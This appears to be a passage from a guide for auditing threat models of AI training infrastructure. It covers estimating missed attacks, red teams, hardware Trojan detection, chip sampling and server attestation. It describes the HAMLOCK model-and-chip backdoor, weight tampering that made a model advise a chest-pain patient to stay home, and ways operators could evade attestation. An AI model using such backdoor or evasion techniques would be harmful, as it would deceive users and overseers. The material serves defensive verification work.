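The developers may also have failed to hide the attacks completely. When they removed the knowledge base altogether, the scores changed by less than 1.2 points, which they attribute to what the models remembered from training. A language model may have read about an attack that the auditor is trying to withhold, so the safest test cases are attacks published after the model's training data ends.

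### Estimating omissions from two teams

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in the next. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes the same technique for software, in which one team leaves the flaws it finds unfixed to see how many a second team also finds. To apply it to a threat model, the auditor gives two teams the same scope and documents and keeps them apart until both have finished.

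Suppose that team A finds 24 attacks, team B finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists (invented numbers). Team B found 12 of team A's 24 attacks, or half. If it found half of all the attacks that exist, its list of 20 suggests a total of

24 × 20 ÷ 12 = 40.

Together the teams found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 attacks, so about 8 are missing. Because the numbers are small, chance alone could put the total as high as about 48.

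The auditor also has to decide when two attacks are the same, such as whether "replace the firmware of the management controller" matches "install a malicious update". If a stricter reading reduces the overlap to 10, the estimate rises to 48 attacks with 14 missing. If a looser reading raises it to 15, the estimate falls to 32 with 3 missing. Someone who doesn't know which result the author hopes for should decide which attacks match.

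The calculation assumes that each team's chance of finding an attack does not depend on whether the other team found it. But some attacks are more obvious than others, and both teams will tend to find those. The invented averages below show how a much larger number of attacks can therefore produce exactly the same lists.

| | Attacks that exist | Team A finds | Team B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
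| Obvious attacks | 20 | 15 | 14 | 10.5 |
| Obscure attacks | 36 | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 56 | 24 | 20 | 12 |

The auditor sees only the bottom row without its first number, and again estimates 40 attacks. The real total is 56, so 24 are missing, three times the estimated 8. If there were also ten attacks that neither team could think of, the real total would be 66, but the auditor would see the same numbers.

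Blind spots of this kind can be large. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compared nine scanning tools on 194 passwords, keys and similar credentials that web applications had exposed. Manual analysis found 27 of them (13.9 per cent) that none of the tools detected. The 194 exclude any credentials that no person or tool found.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that this method does not work for fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs until it fails. It gives the same two reasons, that it is often unclear whether two finds are the same flaw and that the finds are not independent. If the teams have similar backgrounds, an auditor can still use the estimate for a threat model as a rough minimum. An estimate of 8 missing attacks is then a good reason to keep looking, but there may still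 be missing attacks when the estimate is zero.

Teams with different backgrounds cause the opposite error. If one team is all chip designers and the other all network engineers, their lists may hardly overlap, and the formula will greatly overestimate the total. But together they will probably find more attacks, so an auditor who cares more about filling gaps than counting them should choose teams with different specialties.

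A second team is valuable even without the estimate. If each team independently found 36 per cent of the threats, as the teams studied by Scandariato and colleagues did, two teams would together find 59 per cent and six would find more than 90 per cent. Teams with shared blind spots would find fewer.

An auditor can run a language model many times, which makes another method from ecology useful. It estimates the chance that the next observation is a new species as roughly the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. *STADS* (2018) applies this method to fuzzing, treating each kind of program behaviour as a species. Suppose 100 runs of a language model produce 1,000 suggested attacks, and 30 distinct attacks appear only once (invented numbers). About 3 per cent of further suggestions would then be new, so more runs would add little. But the estimate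 covers only attacks the search can reach. If the model never suggests tampering during packaging, the estimate will be low even though the auditor has missed that attack.

### Deleting branches on purpose

The auditor can also test how well the reviewers find missing attacks. *Vulnerability Forecasting* mentions planting flaws in software to measure how many the security testers find. To do the same with a threat model, the auditor deletes several branches from a copy and gives it to reviewers who have not seen the original. The auditor must also remove other traces of the deleted branches, such as a countermeasure whose attack was deleted, or the reviewers may find the gaps by noticing those traces.

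Suppose, with invented numbers, the auditor deletes ten branches and the reviewers notice six of the deletions. The reviewers also report three omissions that the auditor did not create. If they notice real omissions at the same 60 per cent rate, the threat model originally had 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 omissions, and 2 are still undiscovered. However, the auditor can delete only branches that somebody has already thought of, and these are probably easier to notice than real omissions. If the reviewers notice only 30 per cent of real omissions, the threat model originally had 10, and 7 are still undiscovered.

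A bad result is the easiest to interpret. If reviewers approve a training cluster's threat model after all mention of the network has been removed from it, their approval of the original was weak evidence that it was complete. The test is also easy to repeat, as long as the auditor finds new reviewers and makes sure nobody mistakes the damaged copy for the original.

*Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes contests in which organisers plant flaws in a chip design, based on CWE entries and known vulnerabilities. Participants receive the complete design, its specification and a threat model, and look for the flaws. Paria's team worked on altered versions of OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust. Simulation exposed a block that failed to erase its encryption keys properly. Formal verification, which checks a property in every state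 that a model of the design allows, exposed a path by which software could read key material. Automated analysis of the code's structure showed that the design skipped a check on its start-up memory.

Several methods found some of the same flaws, including an error in the erasing of secrets that formal verification, the structural checks and a language model all flagged. Paria and colleagues sensibly used the results of one method to guide the next, so the two-team formula, which assumes independence, doesn't apply to these overlaps.

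### Attacks split between components

Specialists usually check the parts of a system separately, so they may miss an attack that is harmless in each part alone. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor divided between an image-recognition model and the chip that runs it. The attack alters up to three of the model's neurons so that they produce unusually high values whenever an image contains a trigger, such as a small red square. It also adds two hardware Trojans to the chip's design. One detects the high values by reading a few bits, and the other then changes the model's final answer to the one the attacker wants.

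Without the altered chip, the model classifies images with the trigger correctly. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026), two tools for detecting tampered models found nothing, and retraining the model did not remove the signal. When the model ran on the altered chip design, the simplest version of the attack made it misclassify every image with the trigger in all four test datasets.

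The evidence that the chip would pass its own tests is weaker. Amgain and colleagues calculated that the Trojans increased the chip's area by at most about a tenth of a per cent. They argue that hardware tests could not distinguish this from normal manufacturing variation, but they did not run those tests. On one of the three designs, power consumption rose by as much as a few per cent.

The attack also works on inference, the use of a finished model, and the study did not test it on a training run. Amgain and colleagues consider custom chips for devices such as phones and cars, and explicitly exclude GPUs. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that the mechanism should carry over to language models and the team is working on this. Using the attack during training would pose a further problem, because training keeps changing the weights that carry the signal.

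An auditor can still learn from HAMLOCK how the structure of an attack tree can leave out an attack. If a tree has one branch for attacks on the model and another for attacks on the chip, joined by an OR node, it has no place for an attack that needs both. The auditor can look for such attacks by taking components in pairs and asking what a change in one could signal to the other. The six kinds of hardware in the grid above and the model's weights make 21 pairs, which is manageable. There are also 35 combinations of three components, and the auditor will probably have to check only those whose components exchange data directly.

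Testing the parts together also helps, but only if the trigger appears during the test. Bhunia recommends inspecting the finished chips for tampering and monitoring the model's internal behaviour during use. The monitoring might detect the attack when its two halves combine.

### Red teams

A red team plays the attacker. The auditor gives it a goal, such as changing a training run without raising an alarm, and the access and budget that the threat model assumes. It is better not to show the team the attack tree at first, because the listed attacks may steer its thinking. Afterwards, the auditor checks whether the tree includes each successful attack. Any missing attack proves that the tree was incomplete, without estimates or assumptions about independence.

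Failing to find an attack proves much less than finding one. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* gives the example of a fuzzer that runs for 300 hours without finding a flaw, and notes that it is unclear what this implies about the flaws that remain. The same applies to a red team that finds nothing. Islam and colleagues add that this kind of testing relies heavily on human expertise, which limits it most against new threats.

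In the most relevant contest for chips, designers and attackers both knew what kind of attack to expect. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes how 23 chip designers in four competing teams tried to secure the layouts of representative chips against Trojans added during manufacturing, while a red team of three experts kept trying new Trojans and new ways of inserting them. The contest used industry-grade design tools and 7-nanometre technology, which is much closer to current accelerators than the 45-nanometre layouts that Trippel and colleagues analysed.

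The rules required defences to meet every timing and manufacturing constraint, and barred both sides from exploiting the filler components that designers put in unused space. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses that the red team could exploit.

The contest showed that a single leaf of an attack tree can include many different attacks, some of which the attackers devised during the contest. It did not reveal a missing branch, because "Add a circuit during manufacturing" would have been a leaf in every designer's tree. An auditor should therefore ask a red team to try several versions of an attack before accepting that one countermeasure covers the leaf. The designers also outnumbered the three attackers by almost eight to one, whereas a state attacking a real chip could employ far more people.

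AI agents could make red teams cheaper. *MobileCybench* (2026) tested agents on mobile apps with 24 known reference vulnerabilities, none of which the researchers had planted. At least one agent configuration reached 19 of them. The researchers had found and first reported 23 of the 24 themselves, and the apps' maintainers had confirmed 12 of those. Agents can therefore rediscover most of the flaws on a list, but the test did not measure how many flaws the list was missing.

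Mobile apps are also easier to attack repeatedly than a training cluster. An agent could examine copies of a management controller's firmware in the same way, and developers have good reason to try this. But testing whether someone can swap a chip on a repair bench requires a person with access to the bench.

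## Verifying chips

A threat model that lists every attack still fails if its countermeasures don't work, and many countermeasures run on the accelerators. Secure boot, attestation and memory encryption all depend on circuits inside a chip, so one well-placed hardware Trojan could defeat all three. An auditor therefore needs evidence that the chip in the server matches its intended design.

A chip takes several forms before it reaches a server. Engineers write a specification, then describe the circuit in a hardware description language, similar to a programming language. Software converts this description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections, and then into the layout file that goes to a foundry. The foundry prints the layout onto silicon, and an assembly company puts the dies (the bare pieces of silicon) into packages. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware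 Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023) studies this path for a German government agency and treats every contact between the design and an outside party, or that party's tools, as a vulnerability.

Most checks compare one of these forms with another, which serves as the golden reference. If the reference is wrong, the check can pass an altered chip. For example, an attacker might change the layout before the verifier receives a copy, so the finished chip would match that copy. Comparing a chip with its layout would also miss the Trojans in HAMLOCK, the backdoor split between a model and a chip, if they were already in the design.

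| What the verifier has | Check | What a clean result supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit description | Simulation | The design behaves correctly for the inputs tried | Trojans whose trigger nobody tried |
| Circuit description | Formal verification | A stated property holds in every state of the design | Violations of properties that nobody stated |
| Description and netlist | Equivalence checking | Converting the description did not change its logic | Trojans already in the description |
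| Layout and some finished dies | Electron microscopy | The cells in those dies look like the cells in the layout | Look-alike cells, changed dopants, dies that nobody inspected |
| Packaged chip | Functional and electrical tests | The chip works normally under test | Trojans that stay dormant |
| Packaged chip and reference chips | Power measurements | The chip behaves like the reference chips | Trojans that the reference chips share |
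| Packaged chip | Ordinary X-ray and infrared imaging | The large parts are where they should be | Changes smaller than the image can resolve |

Sisejkovic and colleagues note that nobody had reported a hardware Trojan in the wild. Evidence about detection therefore comes from Trojans that researchers designed, and detection rates depend heavily on which Trojans they chose.

### Checking the design

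Faults are easiest to correct before fabrication, because nobody can patch a malicious circuit out of finished silicon. *A Survey on SoC Security Verification Methods at the Pre-silicon Stage* (Kibria, Farahmandi and Tehranipoor) calls security checks at this stage essential but challenging.

Engineers simulate the design in software and compare its responses with the expected ones. A Trojan with a rare trigger will pass unless someone happens to supply that trigger. If the trigger were one particular 64-bit value, for example, a test that tried a billion random values every second would need almost 600 years, on average, to find it. Engineers can also look for parts of the circuit that stayed idle throughout the tests, but some of these will be harmless, such as circuits that handle rare errors.

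Formal verification can find such a trigger without trying every value. An engineer states a property, for example that an encryption key never influences an output except through the cipher, and software tries to prove it. The proof covers only that property, so it could miss a Trojan that corrupts the accelerator's arithmetic without exposing the key. Large designs have too many states to search at once, so engineers often verify one block at a time and make assumptions about its neighbours. An auditor should ask who checked those assumptions.

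Equivalence checking proves that two versions of a design compute the same function. It can show that an outside design company, or the software it used, did not change the logic while producing the netlist. It cannot reveal a Trojan in the original description, which often includes blocks bought from other companies.

According to Sisejkovic and colleagues, a formal guarantee against Trojans requires a complete formal description of the design, a formal description of the defence, and a proof that the defence succeeds. They found that nobody had yet defined a formal process for the whole supply chain. An auditor who reads that a chip is "formally verified" can ask for all three, and will probably find that the proofs cover only selected properties of selected blocks.

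Many verifiers cannot run these checks because the designer keeps the files secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international inspectors could evaluate chip designs and confirm that a few randomly chosen finished chips match them. These inspections would expose some of the designer's most valuable secrets. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) proposes neutral verification bodies and ways of sharing data that protect confidential information.

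### AI assistants for design checks

Verification can take up to 70 per cent of a circuit's development cycle, according to *LLM-Assisted Circuit Verification* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Language models can help by writing test programs and the properties that formal tools try to prove. Hasan and colleagues, who used such a workflow on NVIDIA's open-source accelerator, caution that a generated property is useful only if it compiles, runs correctly and meaningfully constrains the design. A property about a situation that can never occur holds even if the chip contains a Trojan, so a long list of proved properties may be weak evidence that a chip has none.

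Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* describes VeriChat, a University of Florida system that answers questions about chip security and runs checking tools on a design file. For a demonstration, its developers hid a Trojan in a small encryption circuit. The Trojan leaked the secret key after receiving a particular three-byte sequence. A user with no knowledge of the Trojan uncovered it in a short conversation with VeriChat. The system's tools counted the memory elements and flagged several that the circuit should not need. A simulation then supplied the three-byte sequence, and the circuit leaked the key. A formal check also proved that the design could leak data it should protect.

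This demonstrates the workflow convincingly, but the same people planted the Trojan and searched for it. The chip-hacking contests that Paria and colleagues entered were a fairer test in this respect. VeriChat also had the design file, where the trigger is part of the code, and a buyer of finished chips does not have that file.

A human expert who judged VeriChat's answers blind rated their factual accuracy at 87.73 per cent. At that accuracy, if errors were independent, a report with ten claims would be entirely correct about 27 per cent of the time. An auditor can accept a proof that a separate tool has checked, or a simulation that another engineer can repeat, no matter who or what suggested it, but an assistant's statement that it found no hardware Trojan deserves much less weight.

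### Comparing a chip with its layout

Once the foundry has made the chip, a verifier can look at the circuit itself. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 publications on hardware reverse engineering, describes the usual steps, which destroy the chip. A technician removes the package, typically with acid, and then removes material to expose the layer of interest. A scanning electron microscope photographs that layer in small overlapping tiles, and software stitches the images together. One layer can take up to 1,000 images, according to *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), a scoring system for attacks that involve reverse engineering.

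Someone without the layout has to repeat this for every layer and reconstruct the circuit. A verifier who has the layout has much less work to do, because most digital logic consists of standard cells. Engineers take these ready-made circuits from a library, and each contains a few transistors that form, for example, a gate that combines two signals. An image of the transistor layer, taken from the back of the chip, can show whether each cell looks like the type that the layout specifies.

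*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner et al., 2023) reports a test of this method on four chips from successive manufacturing generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. A red team changed cells in the layout files, and a blue team compared the files with images of the real chips to find the changes. Changing the files creates the same kind of mismatch as changing the chips, without the cost of manufacturing Trojans. In *Unlocking Hardware Security*, a talk about the study, Walendy, e7p and Becker explain that taking the images requires advanced laboratory equipment but analysing them does not. Puschner and colleagues released their images and software for others to use.

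In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) later tried a new detection method on the same images. The table gives their figures for both methods. A false alarm is a genuine cell that the software flagged and a person then has to examine.

| Chip | Changed cells | Found by Puschner and colleagues | False alarms | Found by Dorschel and colleagues | False alarms |
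|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

In the 2023 study, the blue team found all 18 changed cells on the three older chips, with 153 false alarms, few enough to check by hand. It missed half of the changes on the 28 nm chip. Puschner and colleagues suggested that this was because the images were poorer at this scale and the cell library was larger and more complex. If poor images were the main cause, a better microscope would solve most of the problem.

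### Cells with opposite logic that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues tested that explanation by separating the cells' appearance from image quality. They focused on vias, small vertical connections that show up as bright dots. For each type of cell, they aligned 50 images and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed nearly all the noise. They then compared cells of the same width but different function. The similarity score is the number of matching vias divided by the number of distinct vias across both cells, so 12 matches out of 16 give a score of 0.75, and identical patterns give a score of 1.

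Five pairs of cells in the 28 nm library scored 1, as did one pair each in the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries. The closest pair in the 65 nm library scored 0.97. Most of the closest pairs had opposite functions. A buffer passes a signal on unchanged and an inverter reverses it, for example, but the two can have the same pattern of vias. A better microscope of the same kind would not help much, because noise was no longer the problem. Dorschel and colleagues expect processes newer than 28 nm to be worse, although they examined only one library per generation.

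An attacker can reverse a signal without moving a wire by replacing a cell with its look-alike. Dorschel and colleagues showed on a small open-source processor design that a few such swaps could remove the barrier between ordinary programs and protected functions. They did not manufacture the altered processor.

In the 2023 experiment, the red team replaced cells without looking for the most similar ones, so its changes were easier to find than a careful attacker's would be. The new method found all 24 of those changes, but it cannot reliably detect a swap between cells with the same pattern. An auditor who sees a detection rate should therefore ask how the red team chose its attacks. The reported false alarms also need checking, because Dorschel and colleagues write that their method reduced them on three of the four chips, but their own figures show a reduction on only two.

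Their proposed fix is to leave the look-alike cells out of the design. The design software can usually build the same logic function from other cells. An attacker can still put an excluded cell from the library on the chip, but it will no longer resemble the cell it replaces, so it can be detected under the microscope. On the 28 nm processor design, excluding nine types of cell in eight variants each increased the chip's area by 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent, and changed its timing by 0.047 per cent.

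The fix is cheap enough that a designer of a security chip would need a good reason not to adopt it. It does have limits:

- It has to happen before fabrication, so it cannot help with accelerators already in use.
- The test design had a target speed of only 50 MHz. Accelerators run many times faster, and the penalty for avoiding certain cells may be larger there.
- The foundry normally supplies the cell library, as Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* explains. If the foundry is a suspect, the verifier should measure similarity on images of a real chip instead of relying on the foundry's documents.
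- Five further pairs in the 28 nm library scored 0.99. Software can usually tell these apart, but not always.

An auditor can ask the designer for the library's similarity scores and the list of excluded cells, then search the final layout for any cell on that list. The search is quick and doesn't require a microscope.

### Changed dopants and swapped dies

Dorschel and colleagues limit their attacker to swapping cells from the same library, and they consider the problem intractable if the attacker has no restrictions. A foundry that controls the whole process could do much more than swap cells.

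One such attack changes the dopants, the small amounts of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. This can change what a transistor does without altering its outline or any of the wires. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues proposed such Trojans in 2013, and *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level* (Schneier, 2018) drew attention to an extended version of their work. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) notes that the changes affect only a few transistors and can go undetected by a chip's built-in self-test. Advanced imaging could detect the changes in theory, but this is extremely difficult in practice for a large design made with the latest technology.

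Other researchers had shown by 2014 that special electron-microscope techniques make dopants visible. Getting uniformly good images of an entire die is difficult, and Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly. A verifier could instead examine the small areas that matter most, such as the circuits that store keys or generate random numbers. That depends on the threat model listing those areas correctly, since the verifier would miss a dopant change anywhere else. Trippel and colleagues' counts of the places where a foundry could add a circuit don't help here, because this attack adds no circuits.

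An assembly company, or someone with access to its factory, could also put a different die into a genuine-looking package. The checks on the original design and die would still be valid, but they would apply to a chip that isn't in the server. Cankaya and colleagues report that Ilhan and colleagues list die substitution among attacks on manufacturing, alongside changed dopants and malicious blocks from outside suppliers. Nobody can patch any of these after deployment.

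Since no single technique is sufficient, Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest checks on the chips whose subversion would do the most damage. For a training cluster, that might mean examining the chips that hold signing keys more closely than those that control the fans. The people who run each layer also need to be independent of one another, because an assembly company that swaps dies could avoid detection if it also ran the final inspection. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) considers adversaries who work together.

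### Tests that leave the chip usable

A verifier who wants to use a chip afterwards has to rely on weaker evidence. Ordinary acceptance tests check that the chip gives correct outputs, which a dormant Trojan does not affect. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) write in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* that functional tests are quick but offer negligible protection against this kind of tampering, while forensic methods such as X-ray tomography and removing a chip's layers take days to weeks per device.

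Power measurements have been proposed as a middle option. A chip's power use varies with the work it does, so extra circuits or altered firmware may leave a trace. Thummala and colleagues recorded the power use of microcontrollers (small, simple processors) as they ran a standard task. They trained a neural network only on recordings from normal devices and used it to flag recordings that looked different. The method needs no examples of attacks, which is an advantage when nobody knows what the Trojan will look like.

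The network must be trained on recordings from normal devices. If the foundry altered every chip in a batch, a network trained on that batch will classify the Trojan as normal. The buyer would have to obtain reference chips from somewhere else or destructively inspect a few to confirm that they are sound. Ageing and normal variation between chips can also hide a small change or cause false alarms.

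This is harder for accelerators because they are larger. If a dormant Trojan drew a thousandth of a watt in an accelerator that draws 1,000 watts (invented numbers), it would add one part in a million to the power draw. A proof of concept on microcontrollers is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on an accelerator, though it is more relevant to the small chips on a server, such as its management controller.

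Inspectors can use X-ray and infrared imaging to examine a chip without destroying it. Ordinary X-ray equipment can reveal faults in the package, such as a missing or unexpected part. Infrared light can show how the larger blocks on a die are arranged, so it might expose a die swap if the substitute looks different. Neither method normally resolves individual cells. According to Dorschel and colleagues, X-ray imaging that comes closer to resolving them needs a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator.

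*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a post on the forum of the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, suggests combining infrared imaging with scan chains. Scan chains are extra wires and registers that designers add to test a chip's internal state. An inspector could use them to put the chip into a known state, then compare its infrared image with the one expected from the design. The post calls this approach only "somewhat promising".

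### How many chips to destroy

Because microscopy destroys the chip, the verifier has to judge a whole shipment from a sample. Let *p* be the fraction of altered chips and *n* the number that the verifier picks at random and inspects. Assume for now that inspection always recognises an altered chip. One pick misses the alteration with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* picks miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

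1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1 per cent of the chips are altered, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips contains no altered ones is about 0.99^*n*. To be 95 per cent confident of including at least one, the verifier needs this chance to be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1, or 299 chips. This number hardly depends on the size of a large shipment, so 299 chips are enough for 100,000 accelerators or for a million.

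A careful attacker will alter fewer chips. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 accelerators have a Trojan, so *p* is 0.01 per cent. The formula then gives a sample of about 30,000 chips, which is slightly too many because the verifier destroys each chip it inspects, leaving fewer to choose from. The chance that a sample of *n* chips misses all ten altered ones is about (1 − *n*/100,000)^10, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 25,900. At a hypothetical price of $30,000 each, the verifier would destroy accelerators worth $777 million for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten.

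Whether ten bad chips matter depends on the attack. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers an agreement that requires AI chips to have certain features, and sets the goal of verifying that "not many" chips lack them. Sampling works for that goal because a state would need thousands of altered chips to train a large model secretly, but not for an attack that needs only one chip, such as extracting a key that verifiers accept. For each leaf that relies on sampling, the auditor should calculate *n* from the number of chips the attacker needs to alter.

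The number of chips to inspect also depends on the stage of the attack. Foundries print a layer of the circuit by shining light through a patterned mask, so an attacker who changes the mask alters every chip made with it. Destroying and inspecting a single chip could then expose the change, if the microscope can reveal it. Someone who swaps dies during assembly, or intercepts a few boxes in transit, can choose exactly how many chips to alter. A threat model that calls for inspecting 299 chips in both cases therefore requires more inspections than are needed to detect a changed mask, and probably too few to detect the later attacks.

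If the inspector recognises an altered chip only with probability *s*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *sp*)^*n*. With *s* at 50 per cent and *p* at 1 per cent, the verifier needs 598 chips instead of 299. This holds only if each altered chip gives an independent chance of detection. If the attacker made the same invisible swap on all of them, an inspector who misses it once will miss it every time, and destroying more chips does not help. Puschner and colleagues missed half of the 28 nm changes, and those changes involved particular cells, so an attacker who used only those cells would have faced much less than a 50 per cent chance of discovery.

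The verifier also has to choose the chips, and should do so after the attacker's last chance to alter them. Testing a sample taken at the foundry cannot detect changes made during shipping.

Inspectors can make mistakes or lie, so the Flashbots forum post suggests slipping some deliberately altered chips into the sample. This resembles deleting branches from a threat model to test its reviewers. The post leaves open what should happen if an inspector misses one of these chips or reports a Trojan in a chip that nobody altered on purpose. One suggestion is to do the analysis in public, as in some vote recounts.

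### The distance from a current accelerator

The published evidence comes from chips much smaller and older than those that train large models. Karadağ and colleagues found 40 publications on chip reverse engineering that disclosed which manufacturing generation they examined. Most dealt with generations from 180 to 28 nm, which foundries introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four dealt with 22 nm or below, where transistors began to take a three-dimensional shape. They found no sign that academic laboratories can reverse-engineer the most advanced processes, and warn that nobody can properly verify current chips as a result. Government or industrial laboratories may be able to do more, but an auditor cannot rely on that until someone demonstrates it.

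NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerator has 208 billion transistors on two dies, and TSMC makes it with a 4 nm-class process. The generation names no longer give the size of any particular part of a transistor, but the features are certainly much smaller than at 28 nm. If the trend that Dorschel and colleagues found continues at these sizes, more cells will look alike.

The scale alone is a serious obstacle. Suppose each die measures 800 square millimetres and a microscope records one pixel every 5 nm, at ten million pixels a second (rough, invented settings). One layer of one die then takes 32 trillion pixels, or 37 days. Photographing that layer on both dies of 299 accelerators would take one microscope about 60 years. More or faster microscopes could shorten this, but the estimate excludes preparing samples and examining false alarms. On the 28 nm test chip, Dorschel and colleagues needed about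 20 hours of laptop time to locate the vias and two to four hours of manual review.

Much of the published research is also hard to reproduce. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce at least some key results for only seven of the 187 publications, mostly because the rest came without usable software or data. Other researchers were able to discover the look-alike cells because Puschner and colleagues had published their images.

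A threat model for a current accelerator can include evidence that the chip's designers checked the logic, perhaps that they avoided look-alike cells, and that an inspector found nothing wrong with certain areas of a few dies. No public evidence yet shows that anyone has compared the whole chip with its layout. If an attack tree lists "microscope inspection" against hardware Trojans, the auditor should ask which generation of chip was inspected, what area was photographed, and how well the method detected deliberate alterations in samples from the same process.

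Verifiers have more options for the devices they bring themselves. They can build these from parts large enough to inspect or, as Cankaya and colleagues do, avoid needing a processor that both sides trust. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an arms-control instrument whose signal path has about 500 separate components, each roughly a centimetre in size. Inspectors can X-ray, test or cut open any of them and compare it with a declared diagram. Someone could still substitute a component during manufacture or shipping, and the study does not specify how many parts to destroy or how often to repeat the inspection.

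## Verifying servers, firmware and device identity

A chip that matches its layout can still run altered firmware, and it shares its server with several other computers that could interfere with it. A verifier relies mainly on attestation to detect such changes and has to decide how much to trust it.

*Attestation in the age of AI*, from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, divides verification among three parties. The vendor endorses each device's identity before shipping it, the device produces signed claims, and the verifier checks the claims against a policy. A mistake by any of the three can make a compromised machine look trustworthy.

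### How a server proves what it is

The manufacturer fuses a private key into the chip, or a secret from which the chip derives one, and signs a certificate for the matching public key. A verifier then treats anything signed with that private key as coming from that chip.

ACM Queue describes how Titan, Google's security chip, checks a server's signed start-up code. When the server powers on, Titan holds the rest of the machine in reset, so the main processor can't run anything. Titan runs code from its own read-only memory, tests its memory for tampering and checks the signature on its own firmware. It then checks the main processor's start-up firmware and releases the machine from reset. If the main processor started first, any malicious firmware would already be running when the check began.

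Titan also mixes the identity of its verified firmware into its keys, so a different firmware version would get different keys and could not pass as the approved one.

A valid signature proves who approved a piece of code, but an old version with a known flaw has a valid signature too. Devices therefore also take measurements, which are hashes of each piece of code, just before running it. The chip combines the measurements in a register that software cannot set directly. Each new measurement *m* changes the register from *r* to

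H(*r* ‖ *m*),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. An altered operating system can lie about itself once it is running, but its measurement is already in the register. Nobody knows a practical way to find a further measurement that would bring the register back to the approved value.

The verifier then sends a fresh nonce, so that an old report cannot be replayed, and the device signs the nonce together with the register's value. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificate back to the manufacturer and compares the measurements with its list of accepted values.

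That list is hard to maintain. Suppose, for illustration, that a server has ten components with firmware and the verifier accepts three versions of each. The register could then end at any of 3^10 = 59,049 valid values. The verifier can avoid listing them all by asking for a log of the individual measurements, recomputing the register from the log, and checking each entry against a list of 30 accepted measurements. Someone still has to remove a version from the list when researchers find a flaw in that version.

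| Step | What it shows | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Key in the chip | The report comes from a particular chip | Nobody has copied the key, and the manufacturer certified only genuine chips |
| Signed start-up code | The manufacturer approved the code | The manufacturer's signing key is safe, and the check has no flaw |
| Measurements | Which code started | The code that takes the first measurement is sound, and nothing important changes later |
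| Signed report with a nonce | The report is recent | The chip that answers is the one doing the work |
| List of accepted values | The verifier trusts these versions | The list covers every component that matters and is up to date |

The assumption about which chip responds matters more to a regulator than to a customer. An operator could forward the verifier's request to a compliant machine elsewhere, which would return a genuine report. A customer can defend against this by encrypting its data so that only the chip that signed the report can read it. A regulator usually has no data to send, so it lacks this defense. A company could attest its compliant servers every day and run forbidden work on others that it never attests.

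### Eclypsium's demonstration on an NVIDIA platform

On 29 October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated a compromise that can occur after a server has started correctly. According to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), NVIDIA partnered with the company on the demonstration, and the compromise could affect a model's reasoning without being visible to traditional security controls.

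According to a CNN story carried by Scripps News, the researchers remotely changed the weights of a model running on an NVIDIA platform. In one scenario, the model then assigned a much higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The change takes less than a minute, and the user sees no sign of it.

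The attacker generally needs to be on a network that reaches the data processing unit (DPU) or the baseboard management controller (BMC), and certain security settings have to be off. The attack uses direct memory access, which lets a card read and write the server's memory without going through the main processor. Lyakhov's earlier attack from a BlueField-3 card also used direct memory access.

An NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that the company had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry did not already know. The spokesperson also said that strong memory access protections can block the attack path. Eclypsium does not dispute that protections exist but says their effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor whom CNN asked to review the findings, called the attacks fundamentally the same as other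 direct memory access attacks and saw no reason to doubt the results.

One common countermeasure is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), a circuit that restricts which parts of memory each device can reach. An auditor can accept that the countermeasure exists, but a threat model that names it needs evidence that it is switched on in every server.

Start-up measurements alone would probably not reveal such an attack. A server loads a model's weights after start-up, so the measurements do not normally include their hashes. Reports signed just before and after the attack could show identical firmware. However, a report that included the state of the memory protections would let the verifier see before an attack that the server was vulnerable.

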